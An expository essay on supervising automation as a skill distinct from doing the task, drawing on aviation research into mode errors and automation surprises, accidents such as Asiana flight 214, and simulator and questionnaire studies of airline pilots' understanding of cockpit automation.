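# Supervising automation as a skill distinct from doing the task

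## What must a supervisor of automation know that a person doing the task need not?

Supervisory control means directing and watching an automatic system, and intervening when needed, instead of doing the task by hand. Airline pilots work this way for most of a flight. So do operators of power stations and chemical plants, and drivers who let the car hold its own speed and lane. People who do a task well can still fail at supervising a machine that does it, often because they cannot predict what the machine will do next. Aviation researchers have studied this failure since the 1980s, when airliners with computer-managed flight paths were new, and it now matters to anyone who oversees an AI system.

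The word "supervisory" comes from an analogy with managing people. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, compare the operator of an automated system to a manager who gives general directions to staff, who turn them into detailed actions and summarize the results. In an automated system, a computer takes the place of the staff. In the strict sense of "supervisory", the computer also closes a control loop by measuring the state of the world through its own sensors, comparing the measurement with a target, and acting to reduce the difference without waiting for the person. The person's work becomes intermittent and mostly mental, whereas manual control is continuous and relies largely on sight and movement. A supervisor therefore needs some way of knowing where to look, because, as Sheridan and Hennessy note, nobody can be aware of everything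 that happens in a complex system acting partly on its own.

### The automated cockpit

Most of the evidence on this comes from automated aircraft cockpits, whose main parts Sarter and Woods (1993) describe in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a set of studies for NASA. The autopilot moves the surfaces that steer the aircraft, and the autothrottle sets engine thrust. For quick changes, pilots direct both through the mode control panel, a row of knobs and buttons. They dial in a target airspeed, heading, altitude or vertical speed and select the kind of automatic control used to reach it. For longer stretches, they use the flight management system (FMS), a computer that stores the planned route and controls the autopilot and engine thrust to follow it. Pilots type in the route as a sequence of targets, which the FMS then works through without further help.

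A small display, the flight mode annunciator, shows which modes are active and which are ready to take over. To work out what the aircraft is about to do, a pilot has to combine the mode names with the route on the map display and the target values on the mode control panel. Modes can also change without the pilot pressing a button, for instance when the aircraft reaches its target altitude and levels off.

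Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into five functions, which form a cycle. In an airliner they look like this:

- Planning is deciding what the computer should do. Before departure the crew settle on a route and a cruising altitude.
- Instructing is putting the plan into the computer. The crew type the route into the FMS, and when an air traffic controller assigns a new altitude, they dial it in on the mode control panel.
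- Monitoring is watching the automatic operation and making small adjustments to its targets. As the aircraft nears the new altitude, the crew check that it has begun to level off.
- Intervening is breaking into the automatic loop, to stop one task and start another or to take over by hand. If the aircraft keeps climbing, a pilot disconnects the autopilot and levels off manually.
- Learning is drawing on experience to plan better. A crew who found themselves too high on an approach with a strong tailwind start the next such descent earlier.

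The list is only a convenient way to divide the work. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, lists six items because he counts noticing that the machine has failed or finished as a separate function. On either list, much of the supervisor's work is directed at the machine. Someone who flies by hand also plans and learns, but doesn't need to translate a plan into another system's terms or judge from the outside whether that system is still carrying it out.

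### Modes, and the trouble with cruise control

A mode is a state of a machine in which it follows one set of rules, so the same input has different effects in different modes. Even a car's cruise control shows the difficulty. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) breaks one such system into five states. The right-hand column below shows what happens in each state when the driver lifts their foot off the gas pedal.

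| State of the cruise control | Who controls the speed | Effect of lifting the foot off the gas pedal |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Driver | The car slows down |
| On, no speed set | Driver | The car slows down |
| On, speed stored, disengaged by the brake | Driver | The car slows down, unless the driver presses "resume" |
| Engaged, driver pressing the gas pedal to go faster | Driver, for now | The car slows to the set speed, then the cruise control takes over |
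| Engaged and active | Cruise control | None: the foot is already off, and the car holds the set speed |

Degani learned about the fourth row on a wet night. He had set the cruise control to 40 miles per hour in slow traffic. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the gas pedal and drove at 60 for about ten miles. By then he had forgotten that the cruise control was engaged, and the car had no indicator to remind him. His exit ramp ran downhill, then uphill into a curve before a busy intersection. He lifted his foot to let the car coast, but when it slowed to just below 40, the cruise control began to accelerate it. He lost control of the car as it sped into the intersection, which was empty.

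Researchers call it a mode error when someone takes an action that would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. Degani drove properly by lifting off the pedal before a curve, and this would have worked if the cruise control had been switched on but not engaged.

According to Andre and Degani, a person needs a complete and accurate mental model of a machine's states and the transitions between them to anticipate what it will do. The person must also be able to sense the events that trigger a transition and keep track of which state the machine is in. On that car, the controls looked the same in the second state as in the fourth, so a driver with a perfect mental model but no memory of the last few miles could not have said what would happen when they released the pedal. The incident is a single anecdote, but this conclusion follows from the design of the controls.

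In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues find the same structure in an airliner, where the results were far worse. On the 737 MAX, an electric motor can tilt the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, which pushes the nose up or down. Several automatic systems can command that motor. If the autopilot fails and drives the nose down, pulling back on the control column trips a switch that stops the motor. If the command comes from MCAS, a program meant to make the aircraft handle like the previous model, the switch is disabled, so the same pull does not stop the motor. A pilot who does not know which system is commanding the motor cannot predict whether pulling back will stop it.

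The crew of Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, did not know that MCAS existed. The captain still kept the aircraft flying through 21 MCAS activations by countering each one with the thumb switch on his control column. He then handed over to the first officer, who did not counter them enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea. A faulty sensor had also set off a continuous stall warning and a string of contradictory alerts, so the crash cannot be attributed solely to the crew's ignorance of MCAS. But the captain's handling of the aircraft only gave the crew more time, and they still did not know what he was countering.

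### What pilots ask

Pilots had been describing this gap for decades. For *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, Wiener (1989) spent three years studying Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. He found them enthusiastic about the aircraft but divided over how automation affected workload and errors. According to Sarter and Woods, Wiener liked to say that the three most common questions on a highly automated flight deck are "What is it doing?", "Why is it doing that?" and "What will it do next?" Sarter and Woods added a fourth, about how the crew had got into that mode. Barshi and colleagues credit Wiener himself with a similar fourth question, and write that pilots still ask such questions. The list is an observer's saying more than a measurement, and its wording varies between sources.

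A pilot supervising automation must work out what the computer is doing, why, and what it will do next, which are questions about the computer rather than about flying. A pilot who flies by hand knows why the nose is going down, because the pilot is pushing it down. When a computer is pushing it down, the pilot has to read the displays to see what the computer is doing and know the rules of the current mode to understand why. Predicting what it will do next requires both, along with some idea of what is about to happen to the aircraft.

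In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) conclude from the evidence that new automation gives people new things to know, because their role shifts towards managing the system and handling its anomalies. This contradicts a common belief that spending on automation will allow lower spending on human expertise. The airline training managers they talked to agreed that there was more to learn, especially about how to work the system in different situations, and some said that manufacturers were building systems that airlines didn't have enough time to teach.

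### Competence, understanding and attention

A supervisor may need three distinct things. Domain competence is the ability to do the task or to judge whether the machine has done it well. System-specific understanding is knowing what a particular automatic system responds to, what it will do next and where it fails. Sustained attention is the ability to keep watching through long periods when nothing goes wrong.

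A supervisor who lacks domain competence may know exactly what the machine has done and still be unable to take over. For example, a pilot may see that the autopilot has disconnected and then fly badly. Pilots worry about this. In comments published by the Flight Safety Foundation (2010), one complained that his co-pilots used the automation far too much and that their skills suffered. Another wrote, "As I hand-fly less, I become more dependent on the automation." These comments are impressions, so they are better evidence of pilots' worry than of an actual decline in skill.

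A person who lacks system-specific understanding may be able to do the task, and may be watching closely, but still expect the wrong thing. *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024) gives the example of Korean Air Lines flight 007, which Soviet forces shot down in 1983 after it strayed off course. The autopilot had stayed in heading mode, which holds a compass direction, instead of switching to navigation mode, which follows the planned route. Barshi thinks the crew's failure to recognise this was probably part of the cause. ACT ARC, a committee that advises the US aviation regulator on airline training, holds that calling out the mode matters less than understanding its consequences and anticipating the next mode.

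Lapses of attention are easiest to see in cars. Barshi mentions Tesla drivers who have slept while the car kept its distance from the vehicle ahead and followed the curves of the road. He distinguishes being in the loop, with direct control of the machine, from being on the loop, where the only job is to make sure the automation does what its designers intended and to step in if it does not. Being on the loop is harder. In Barshi's example, someone supervising a coffee maker through the night would get little sleep, and would need to know the machine's whole sequence of states to have any idea when to check on it.

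The coffee maker also shows that attention and understanding are not fully separable. Sarter and Woods make the same point about pilots, who have to predict when a mode change is due so that they look at the right indication at the right moment, but don't have to stare at the mode display for hours. A supervisor with a poor mental model will watch the wrong things, however diligently. Some carmakers now fit cameras that sound an alert when the driver's eyes leave the road. Those cameras can detect a sleeping driver, but they would have detected nothing wrong with Degani on his exit ramp. His case is hard to classify, since he presumably understood cruise control well enough but had lost track of its state.

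The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Flight Path Management Advisory Circular* (2022) divides the work similarly, listing manual flying, managing automated systems and pilot monitoring as separate topics for training and procedures. This is a sensible way to organise a syllabus, but it does not prove that the three are separate abilities, or that being good at one helps little with the others.

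The same distinction is mostly unsettled for AI. Rules on automated decisions often assume a competent human who can step in when the system goes wrong. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), calls for oversight by someone with the "authority and competence to change the decision". For a model that assesses loan applications, competence could mean being able to assess an application unaided, or knowing which applications the model tends to get wrong. A person may have one of these skills without the other, and it is unclear which the rules require.

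## How does a skilled pilot lose track of what the automation is doing?

Pilots usually lose track of automation that is working as designed. The autopilot enters a mode the crew did not knowingly select, and a small label changes on a display. The crew expect something else and don't look at the label, so they find out only when the aircraft fails to level off or starts to climb. Researchers call this an automation surprise, in which working automation does something its operator did not expect or fails to do something the operator did expect. By then the crew have already lost mode awareness, the knowledge of which mode the automation is in, how it will behave in that mode and which mode comes next.

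### Why the older idea of mode error was too narrow

Psychologists developed the idea of mode error from simple devices such as word processors. Someone who presses a key to delete a line while the program is set to insert text gets a stray letter instead. The program changes mode only on command, so the user must do something for the error to occur, and the user can stop at any time to work out what went wrong.

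Sarter and Woods extended the idea because cockpit automation had become too complex for it. Early automated systems had few modes, and one indicator in a fixed place could show the setting for each function. In the airliners they studied, pilots had at least five ways to change altitude, and the mode indications were spread over several displays. The modes also interacted, so the effect of pressing a button could depend on what the rest of the system was doing.

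These systems also make indirect mode changes, which happen without an immediate command from the pilot. For example, they may change mode to level off at a target altitude or to keep the aircraft out of an unsafe condition. A pilot can also change the mode by accident, with an input meant only to change a number.

A pilot can make a mode error by doing nothing, unlike a writer at a keyboard, who has to type something to make one. Once the crew have programmed it, a flight management system can fly the aircraft from takeoff to landing, and a pilot who has misjudged its mode may fail to step in. A wrong setting may have no visible effect for a long time. Either of the two pilots can also change the settings without the other's agreement.

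The crash of an Indian Airlines Airbus A320 at Bangalore in February 1990 involved a mode change of this kind. The aircraft entered "open descent", in which the engines go to idle and the autopilot controls speed by raising or lowering the nose. Pilots could select this mode by dialling in a lower altitude and pulling the altitude knob. But if the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude, dialling in a lower one activated the mode without pulling the knob. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not realise the aircraft was so close to the target, so did not expect or check for a mode change. Without engine power, the aircraft could hold its speed only by descending too fast. The crew discovered what had happened ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

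### How a surprise develops

According to Woods and Sarter, automation is most likely to surprise a crew when it acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the crew's mental model of it has a gap, and the displays give weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

Feedback can be weak even when the information is on the display. In one airliner that Sarter and Woods describe, pilots entered either a rate of descent or an angle of descent in the same window, and the computer interpreted the number according to the display mode. In that window, 2,500 feet per minute and 2.5 degrees looked almost the same. Designers had also reduced or removed some cues that pilots used to pick up without trying, such as the movement of the throttles and changes in noise.

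A pilot with a gap in their mental model of the automation will predict its behavior wrongly, and so won't check the mode display when they need to. Some gaps come from treating the computer like a colleague. In a simulator study, Sarter and Woods saw several pilots enter new flight-path targets without activating a mode that would fly to them, then be surprised when the aircraft did not respond. A human co-pilot would have understood that the pilots wanted to fly to the new targets.

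Woods and Sarter report that crews generally notice the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour, not from the displays. The aircraft flies past the point where it should have started down, or through the altitude where it should have levelled off. There may be little time left, and the crew have to work out what the computer is doing while they deal with the aircraft. They also tend to have to give the automation the most attention when they have the least to spare, since an unusual or fast-moving situation calls for more checking, reprogramming and talking. If they intervene based on the same faulty mental model, they can make things worse.

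Most automation surprises end harmlessly. Woods and Sarter call the exceptions "going sour" accidents, in which crew and automation together turn a minor, recoverable event into a serious one. These accidents are rare because skilled people usually catch the problem, and because other things have to go wrong too, such as fatigue or poor communication. Those other factors also make it hard to say how much the automation surprise contributed to any one crash.

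### A new altitude at the wrong moment

A pilot can start to lose track of what the autopilot is doing after a single turn of a knob. *Pilot-Autopilot Interaction*, by Degani and Heymann, describes an airliner autopilot that responds to the same input in two ways. To climb, the pilot sets a target altitude and selects Vertical Speed mode, which makes the aircraft climb at a chosen rate. Before the aircraft reaches the target, the autopilot switches by itself to Capture mode and gradually levels the aircraft off.

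The altitude at which Capture begins varies, because a fast climb needs more room to level off. Degani, Heymann and colleagues (2000), in *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction*, give the condition that triggers it. For a steady climb it amounts to

*d* = *v*² / 2*a*

where *d* is the height still to climb when Capture begins, *v* is the rate of climb and *a* is the vertical acceleration that the autopilot uses to level off. An aircraft climbing twice as fast therefore enters Capture four times as far below its target.

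This capture-start altitude determines what happens if the pilot dials in a new altitude during Capture. For a climbing aircraft, the relevant part of the autopilot works like this:

```
VERTICAL SPEED, with a target altitude
   |
   |  automatic: the target is near
   v
CAPTURE
   |
   |-- automatic: target reached ---------> HOLD ALTITUDE
   |
   |-- pilot dials an altitude ABOVE
   |   the capture-start altitude --------> VERTICAL SPEED,
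   |                                        with the new target
   |
   +-- pilot dials an altitude BELOW
       the capture-start altitude --------> VERTICAL SPEED,

with no target
```

Suppose the aircraft is climbing from 5,000 to 9,000 feet and enters Capture mode at 7,000. At 8,500 feet, an air traffic controller tells the crew to descend. If the controller asks for 8,000 feet and the pilot dials that in, the aircraft descends to 8,000 and levels off. If the controller asks for 6,000 feet and the pilot dials that in, the aircraft keeps climbing, with no altitude at which it will stop. A pilot who thinks the aircraft always goes to the altitude in the window would expect it to descend to 6,000.

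| Moment | What the pilot believes | What the autopilot does | Label on the mode display |
|---|---|---|---|
| The climb starts at 5,000 feet | The aircraft will level off at 9,000 | Climbs towards 9,000 | Vertical Speed |
| The aircraft passes 7,000 feet | The aircraft will level off at 9,000 | Begins to level off | Capture |
| At 8,500 feet, the pilot dials in 6,000 | The aircraft will now descend to 6,000 | Drops the target and keeps the current rate of climb | Vertical Speed |
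| The aircraft passes 9,000 feet | The aircraft is on its way to 6,000 | Keeps climbing | Vertical Speed |

The first and last rows have the same label, although the aircraft has a target in only one of them. To tell them apart, the pilot has to compare the aircraft's altitude with the number in the window and notice that the gap is growing.

One crew reported to NASA's aviation incident database that they had just passed 26,500 feet on the way to 27,000 when a controller told them to descend to 24,000. The autopilot was already in Capture mode when the first officer dialled in the new altitude, and the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet per minute. Neither pilot noticed such a gentle climb, and no altitude warning sounded. They found out when the controller asked for their altitude and they read off 28,500 feet. At 300 feet per minute, the aircraft had been above 27,000 feet for about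 five minutes.

### Could the crew have known?

Degani and colleagues compare three things to decide whether a pilot could have predicted such an event: a machine model, a user model and the display. The machine model sets out the autopilot's states and the events that move it from one to another. The user model is the pilot's own model of those states and events, which the researchers reconstruct from the manufacturer's training manuals. The display shows the pilot some of the machine's states and events. The researchers have to judge all three against a task, which here is to tell at every moment whether the aircraft will eventually level off at the altitude in the window.

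A user model can be adequate even if it is much simpler than the machine. If a button always produces the same result by one of two internal routes, a pilot who cares only about the result can ignore the routes. But if one route would deploy the thrust reversers in flight, the pilot needs to know what determines the route and needs a display that shows which one the machine will take.

The test consists of running the machine model and the user model side by side. Each time the machine changes state, the analyst moves the user model forward using only the information available to the pilot. The user model and display are adequate for the task if they meet two conditions:

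- Whenever the machine makes a change that the display shows, the user model contains a matching change. If it doesn't, the pilot's picture of the machine is simply wrong.
- An event that looks the same to the pilot never leads to two outcomes that the task requires the pilot to tell apart.

The autopilot fails the second condition. The machine model has twelve kinds of event, and the user model keeps five of them and merges the other seven into two. One of the merged events is "the pilot changes the altitude setting". When this happens during Capture, the aircraft sometimes flies towards the new target and sometimes climbs endlessly, and the pilot cannot predict which. The analysis also found a similar ambiguity in the wheel that sets the rate of climb.

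Teaching pilots the rule would not solve the problem, because they would still need to know the capture-start altitude, which no display showed or stored. A pilot would have to read it off the altitude scale at the instant the autopilot entered Capture and remember it. Displaying the number would not help a pilot who had never heard of the rule, either. Degani and Heymann conclude that the display has to change unless the designers change the autopilot itself.

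The incident at 27,000 feet supports this argument less than it first seems to. In Degani and colleagues' reconstruction, the training manual implied that an aircraft in Capture would never level off at an altitude it had already passed. That is wrong for 8,000 feet in the worked example but was right for the 24,000 feet the first officer dialled in. A pilot who remembered the manual would have expected the climb to continue. Something simpler than the hidden rule surprised the crew, and nothing on the display made it obvious.

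The test is also only a minimum, because it shows whether an attentive pilot with a particular user model could predict the machine. Someone who passes it could still be tired, looking elsewhere, or unable to recall the rule in time. The test also requires a complete machine model in which every input has one definite result. None of this formal work is needed to see that Degani's cruise control would fail.

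### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 arriving from Seoul hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died. In its report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found both a misunderstanding of the automation and a good deal of poor flying.

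Both pilots at the controls were experienced, according to the flying hours that *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) cites from the report. The pilot flying had 9,684 hours and had been a captain on the Boeing 737 and Airbus A320, but he was still training on the 777 and had flown it for only 33.5 hours outside the simulator. The instructor beside him had 12,307 hours, 3,208 of them on the 777, and was supervising a trainee for the first time. A third pilot was observing from a seat behind them.

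The glideslope, a radio signal that guides aircraft down at the right angle, was out of service, so the crew were making a visual approach. They let the aircraft get too high. About five nautical miles from the runway they were still 450 feet above the published altitude, and the pilot flying set 3,000 feet in the altitude window, ready for a climb if they had to abandon the landing. The autothrottle then went through three modes in quick succession:

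1. **Speed.** The autothrottle was adjusting thrust to hold the airspeed that the crew had selected.
2. **Thrust.** To descend faster, the pilot flying selected "flight level change", a mode that takes the aircraft to the altitude in the window. But the window now read 3,000 feet, which was above the aircraft, so the autopilot raised the nose and the autothrottle added power for a climb.
3. **Hold.** The pilot disconnected the autopilot, pulled the thrust levers back to idle and pushed the nose down. Moving the levers by hand put the autothrottle into Hold, in which it leaves them where they are and does not control airspeed.

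None of the three pilots noticed the change to Hold. The pilot flying had not called out his selection of flight level change, as the airline's procedures required, and the instructor was probably busy with the flaps. The pilot flying believed that the autothrottle was "always working" and would go back to controlling speed after he moved the levers. He also thought that it would activate by itself if the aircraft became too slow, but that feature did not work in Hold mode.

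At 500 feet, the airspeed was on target at 137 knots, and the aircraft was only slightly too high. But the speed was falling fast, and the engines were still at idle. The aircraft soon dropped below the correct path, and the instructor said, "It's low." The pilot flying apparently took this as a remark about height and pulled back on the control column, which slowed the aircraft further. He still trusted the autothrottle, so he did not add power. The crew began to abandon the landing only below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away.

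Another hidden condition in the autothrottle could have prevented this. It would have returned to Speed mode and held 137 knots if both flight directors, the guidance symbols on the two pilots' displays, had been off at the same moment. Each has its own switch, and Asiana pilots had an informal habit of switching both off and then turning one back on. This crew loosely followed that habit, but the two switches were never off at the same time.

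The NTSB concluded that the pilot had unintentionally switched off automatic speed control because of a "faulty mental model" of the automation. It also found that mode error was more likely because the system was complex and Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training described it inadequately. The board's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) to the US aviation regulator called for a review of how the 777's automation controls airspeed and for training that shows pilots when the autothrottle will not protect them from flying too slowly. Boeing disagreed that its system had contributed to the crash.

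Many of the 777 pilots whom the investigators interviewed also did not realise that the autothrottle could become dormant, according to an article in HindSight (2014), an aviation safety magazine. But Rosenkrans (2015), in *Lasting Impact*, reports that an Asiana ground instructor remembered warning his students about it, including the pilot who was flying that day. If so, the pilot had been told the crucial fact but did not use it when it mattered. Sarter and Woods had seen a similar problem, which they called inert knowledge, in simulator sessions where pilots could explain the automation afterwards but had not applied that knowledge in flight.

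Mode confusion does not fully explain the crash, though. The descent was going badly before the pilot selected flight level change, and the NTSB's statement of probable cause lists the crew's mismanagement of it first. When Boeing test pilots tried the approach in a simulator from about five miles out, they could not stabilise it by 500 feet without exceeding Asiana's limits on descent rate. Under the airline's rules, the crew should have abandoned the landing at 500 feet because the engines were at idle and the aircraft was descending too fast. They continued, which is common. Lacagnina cites the report's figure that crews continue about 97% of unstable approaches to a landing. The NTSB also listed fatigue, weak supervision by the instructor and poor communication as contributing factors.

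The crew's failure to watch their airspeed was partly a lapse in monitoring and partly a result of misunderstanding the automation. The airspeed was displayed in front of them, but the instructor took about 17 seconds to notice that it was too low, and the pilot flying took at least 24. According to Rosenkrans, William Bramble, one of the NTSB's investigators, told a safety conference that the crew's mistaken beliefs had affected where they looked. They thought the autothrottle was controlling the airspeed, so they watched it less closely.

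The pilot's flying skills were also at fault. This was his first visual approach in a 777 without a glideslope outside the simulator, and he told investigators that he found it stressful. After disconnecting the autopilot, he never trimmed the aircraft to relieve the force he needed on the control column. He was already pulling with 15 to 20 pounds of force at the correct approach speed, so he was less likely to feel the extra pull needed as the aircraft slowed. The NTSB staff's slides, *Operational Factors*, describe him as experienced but lacking "critical flying skills". He could have noticed the falling speed and added power without knowing anything about Hold mode. Asiana encouraged its pilots to use the automation as much as possible, and the board thought that with more practice at flying the 777 by hand he would most likely have done so.

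## Do flying skill and experience protect pilots from these failures?

Flying skill and experience protect pilots only partly. Pilots on automated aircraft learn the functions they use every week, but they learn much less about how the automation behaves in rare situations, and even very experienced pilots miss things on the displays. A crash like that of Asiana flight 214 can't show how much experience helps, because nobody knows how many other pilots with the same training would have noticed that the autothrottle had gone into Hold. Researchers have therefore given the same problems to many pilots and counted how many got them right.

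### Stopping on the runway at 40 knots

Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots each fly for an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen of them already flew the aircraft for a living and averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits. The other six were finishing their training on it and averaged more than 5,000 hours of flying, none of it in a highly automated aircraft. An instructor played the other pilot and the air traffic controller, and an observer sat behind them taking notes.

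The researchers built the flight around problems that pilots had described in an earlier survey, so they did not have to wait for them to occur by chance. When an event would have taken too long to simulate, they asked the pilot during a quiet moment how he or she would respond.

Routine work went well. Fewer than six of the 20 had any trouble changing the route, setting up a holding pattern or an instrument approach, or entering altitude limits. But by Sarter and Woods's count, more than 14 fell short on each of seven other tasks. The most striking was an aborted takeoff. Just before takeoff, the researchers asked each pilot how they would stop the aircraft if they had to abort at 40 knots. The answer depends on what the autothrottle is doing at that speed:

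| Speed during the takeoff roll | Label on the mode display | What the autothrottle does | If the pilot pulls the thrust levers back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 64 knots | N1 | Drives the levers to takeoff thrust | They move forward again, unless the pilot disconnects the autothrottle |
| 64 knots and above | THR HOLD | Leaves the levers where they are | They stay back |

Sixteen of the 20 pilots said they would pull the throttles back, reverse the thrust and brake. This works above 64 knots, and it would work at any speed in an aircraft without an autothrottle. At 40 knots it would be a mode error, because the autothrottle stays engaged and acts to restore takeoff thrust while the pilot is trying to stop.

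Only four of the 20 pilots disconnected the autothrottle straight away, and one of them thought it was standard procedure and didn't know what would happen otherwise. The researchers then asked the other 16 whether they would disconnect it. Three realised that they had left it out. Two weren't sure and said they would hold the levers back by hand, just in case. The remaining 11 still missed it.

The pilots' answers are good evidence of a gap in knowledge but weaker evidence of what they would have done on a runway. Describing an abort is easier than performing one in some ways and harder in others. It can be harder because a pilot who felt the levers creep forward might well hold them back without knowing why they were moving.

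Sarter and Woods found similar gaps when they asked the pilots which labels they expected to see on the mode display during the takeoff roll. Five named both important labels, N1 and THR HOLD, twelve named one, and three named neither. Only one pilot could predict the full sequence.

Later in the flight, the autopilot was in approach mode and had locked on to the radio beams that guide an aircraft down to the runway. The researchers asked each pilot how they would get out of that mode if a controller ordered a sudden change of heading and altitude because of other traffic. Only three pilots knew all three ways to do it, and seven knew none. Another seven suggested at least one method that worked and at least one that didn't, such as pressing the approach button a second time. With another aircraft close by, a pilot would have little time to find out which methods worked.

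### What time on the aircraft taught

The 14 line pilots did clearly better than the six trainees on three tasks. They were also much less likely to enter a new target, such as a different altitude, and then forget to activate a mode that would fly to it.

| Task | Trainees who had difficulty (of 6) | Line pilots who had difficulty (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Using the FMS to fly outbound along a line from a radio beacon | 6 | 7 |
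| Saying what happens if the selected rate of climb is too high | 6 | 5 |
| Programming a descent from cruise to avoid traffic | 5 | 0 |
| Activating a mode after entering a new target | 5 | 2 |

Each of these depends on a quirk of the system. For example, the FMS can only fly towards a point, so to fly away from a beacon, the pilot has to create a point further along the line. If the selected rate of climb is too high, the autopilot drops it and switches to another mode to keep the airspeed safe. The trainees were experienced pilots, but they had not learned such things in their 5,000 hours of flying.

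Line pilots also seemed to consider the circumstances more when choosing their tools. When they had to join the beacon's line at low altitude, 93% used the mode control panel, which is quicker and lets the pilot keep looking up. For an unplanned descent from 29,000 feet, where they had time, 79% programmed the FMS. Most trainees did the opposite, using the FMS to join the line and the simpler panel for the descent. All of them also used the panel for a climb at low altitude. Sarter and Woods's own figures therefore don't support their claim that the trainees tended to use the highest level of automation whatever the context.

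Sarter and Woods report no major difference between the two groups on the aborted takeoff or the other tasks that most pilots failed. With only six trainees, they could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, most of the line pilots could not say how to stop the aircraft at 40 knots, despite averaging 1,000 hours in automated cockpits. Pilots rarely have to abort a takeoff, so they have little chance to learn this on the job.

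### Inert knowledge and miscalibration

Sarter and Woods attribute some of the failures to inert knowledge, which pilots can recite but don't use when they need it. They had watched ten crews train for the 737-300 and seen that a pilot could describe what the autothrottle does during a normal takeoff and climb but struggle to apply that knowledge to an aborted takeoff.

In the experiment, inert knowledge explains only a small part of the trouble pilots had with the aborted takeoff. Three pilots (15%) knew how the autothrottle worked but did not use that knowledge until someone prompted them. Another 13 (65%) did not understand how it behaved during takeoff, so a reminder would not have helped them.

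The other idea is miscalibration, in which an expert misjudges which parts of a subject they understand and is confident about things they have wrong. One pilot said after the flight, "I never knew that I did not know this."

The FMS offers many ways of doing the same job, so pilots can use a few familiar ones and avoid the rest. Situations that would expose a gap in their knowledge are rare, and when one occurs, the displays give so little feedback that pilots may not realise they misunderstood anything.

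The evidence for miscalibration is weaker than the evidence for the gaps in pilots' knowledge. Sarter and Woods compare the experiment with their earlier survey, in which 45% of 135 pilots agreed that there were still modes and features of the 737-300's FMS that they didn't understand. The pilots in the simulator, especially the line pilots, had more and worse problems than those answers would suggest. But the survey and the experiment involved different pilots, and only about 15% of those who received the survey replied. The researchers also didn't ask the pilots in the simulator how sure they were of each answer, which would have tested miscalibration directly. And someone can reasonably feel that they understand an autopilot without remembering the altitude at which its go-around mode becomes available, one of the questions most pilots got wrong.

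The same survey weakly suggests that experience with similar systems helps. Only 11% of pilots who had flown another highly automated aircraft before the 737-300 said there were modes they didn't understand, compared with 54% of those who had not. But if pilots misjudge how well they understand the modes, some of this difference could reflect greater confidence rather than better understanding.

### Five surprises on paper

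A much larger study, *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, tested understanding directly, outside the cockpit. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe gave 202 airline pilots written descriptions of events in which automation did something unexpected without malfunctioning, and asked them to list as many possible causes as they could. The researchers discarded 24 questionnaires that were too unclear or incomplete, leaving 178. The pilots' flying experience ranged from 205 to 20,500 hours.

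Every pilot was given one of the five events, a turn after takeoff, and each of the other four was given to half the pilots. The researchers accepted an explanation if it named an accurate cause, even if the pilot didn't say how that cause produced the behaviour. The last column gives the pilots whose explanations were all acceptable.

| What the aircraft did | Why | Pilots who explained it |
|---|---|---|
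| Flew through the radio beam that marks the runway's centreline, then turned back towards it | It met the beam at too sharp an angle, too fast or too close in | 74 of 89 (83%) |
| Kept climbing after the pilot dialled in a lower altitude | The autopilot was already capturing the previous altitude | 44 of 89 (49%) |
| Flew straight on after takeoff, although the pilot had selected a turn | The automation holds the takeoff track up to a certain altitude | 86 of 178 (48%) |
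| Stayed on its heading after the pilot entered a new runway | The change left a gap in the stored route | 26 of 89 (29%) |
| Missed the altitude limits on a correctly programmed descent | The FMS's calculations, which depend on the aircraft's position, height and speed, did not work out | 19 of 89 (21%) |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 19% to 86%, but 19 and 86 are the numbers of pilots in the paper's table, not percentages.

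Mauro and colleagues think pilots did best on the first event because they meet the same problem when flying by hand. A pilot who approaches the beam too fast and at too sharp an angle will overshoot it unless they start the turn early or bank more steeply than usual. Anyone who has done this can see why the autopilot, which must follow its programmed rules, would overshoot too.

The next two events have no such equivalent. Nothing prevents a pilot flying by hand from turning soon after takeoff, or from levelling off at a new altitude when a controller asks. To explain what the automation did, the pilot has to remember a rule that exists only inside the automation. On most aircraft, the crew cannot see or change the altitude at which the automation stops holding the takeoff track.

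The last two events depend on how the FMS stores and uses its data. Approach procedures are usually tied to a particular runway, so changing the runway can break the stored route, and the aircraft may then hold its last heading. This doesn't happen if the pilot changes the runway before a point that both approaches share. To a pilot who doesn't know this, runway changes seem to work on some days and not on others.

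This explanation may be right, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the results, and five events are few to test it on. The events also differ in other ways, including how many steps the automation goes through and how much of its data the pilot can see. The descent doesn't fit the explanation well. Every pilot has had to get down to a given altitude by a given point when flying by hand, yet fewer pilots explained that event than any other. Perhaps a manual equivalent helps only when the pilot can also see the numbers the automation is using. In the descent, the FMS does the calculation out of sight and doesn't always warn the crew that the aircraft will miss the limit.

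Mauro and colleagues found no evidence that rank, years of flying, total hours or recent hours predicted how well pilots explained the events. Where pilots had learned about automation made no detectable difference either. The captains reported an average of 9,435 hours in automated aircraft, against 2,080 for the first officers, but explained the events no better. Pilots with more automation experience did slightly worse, though the difference could plausibly be due to chance (p = .07).

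The captains did, however, rate the FMS as more reliable, predictable and understandable than the first officers did. Since they explained it no better, their higher ratings for understandability look like miscalibration. Even so, pilots who found the FMS more predictable gave better explanations of it, whatever their rank.

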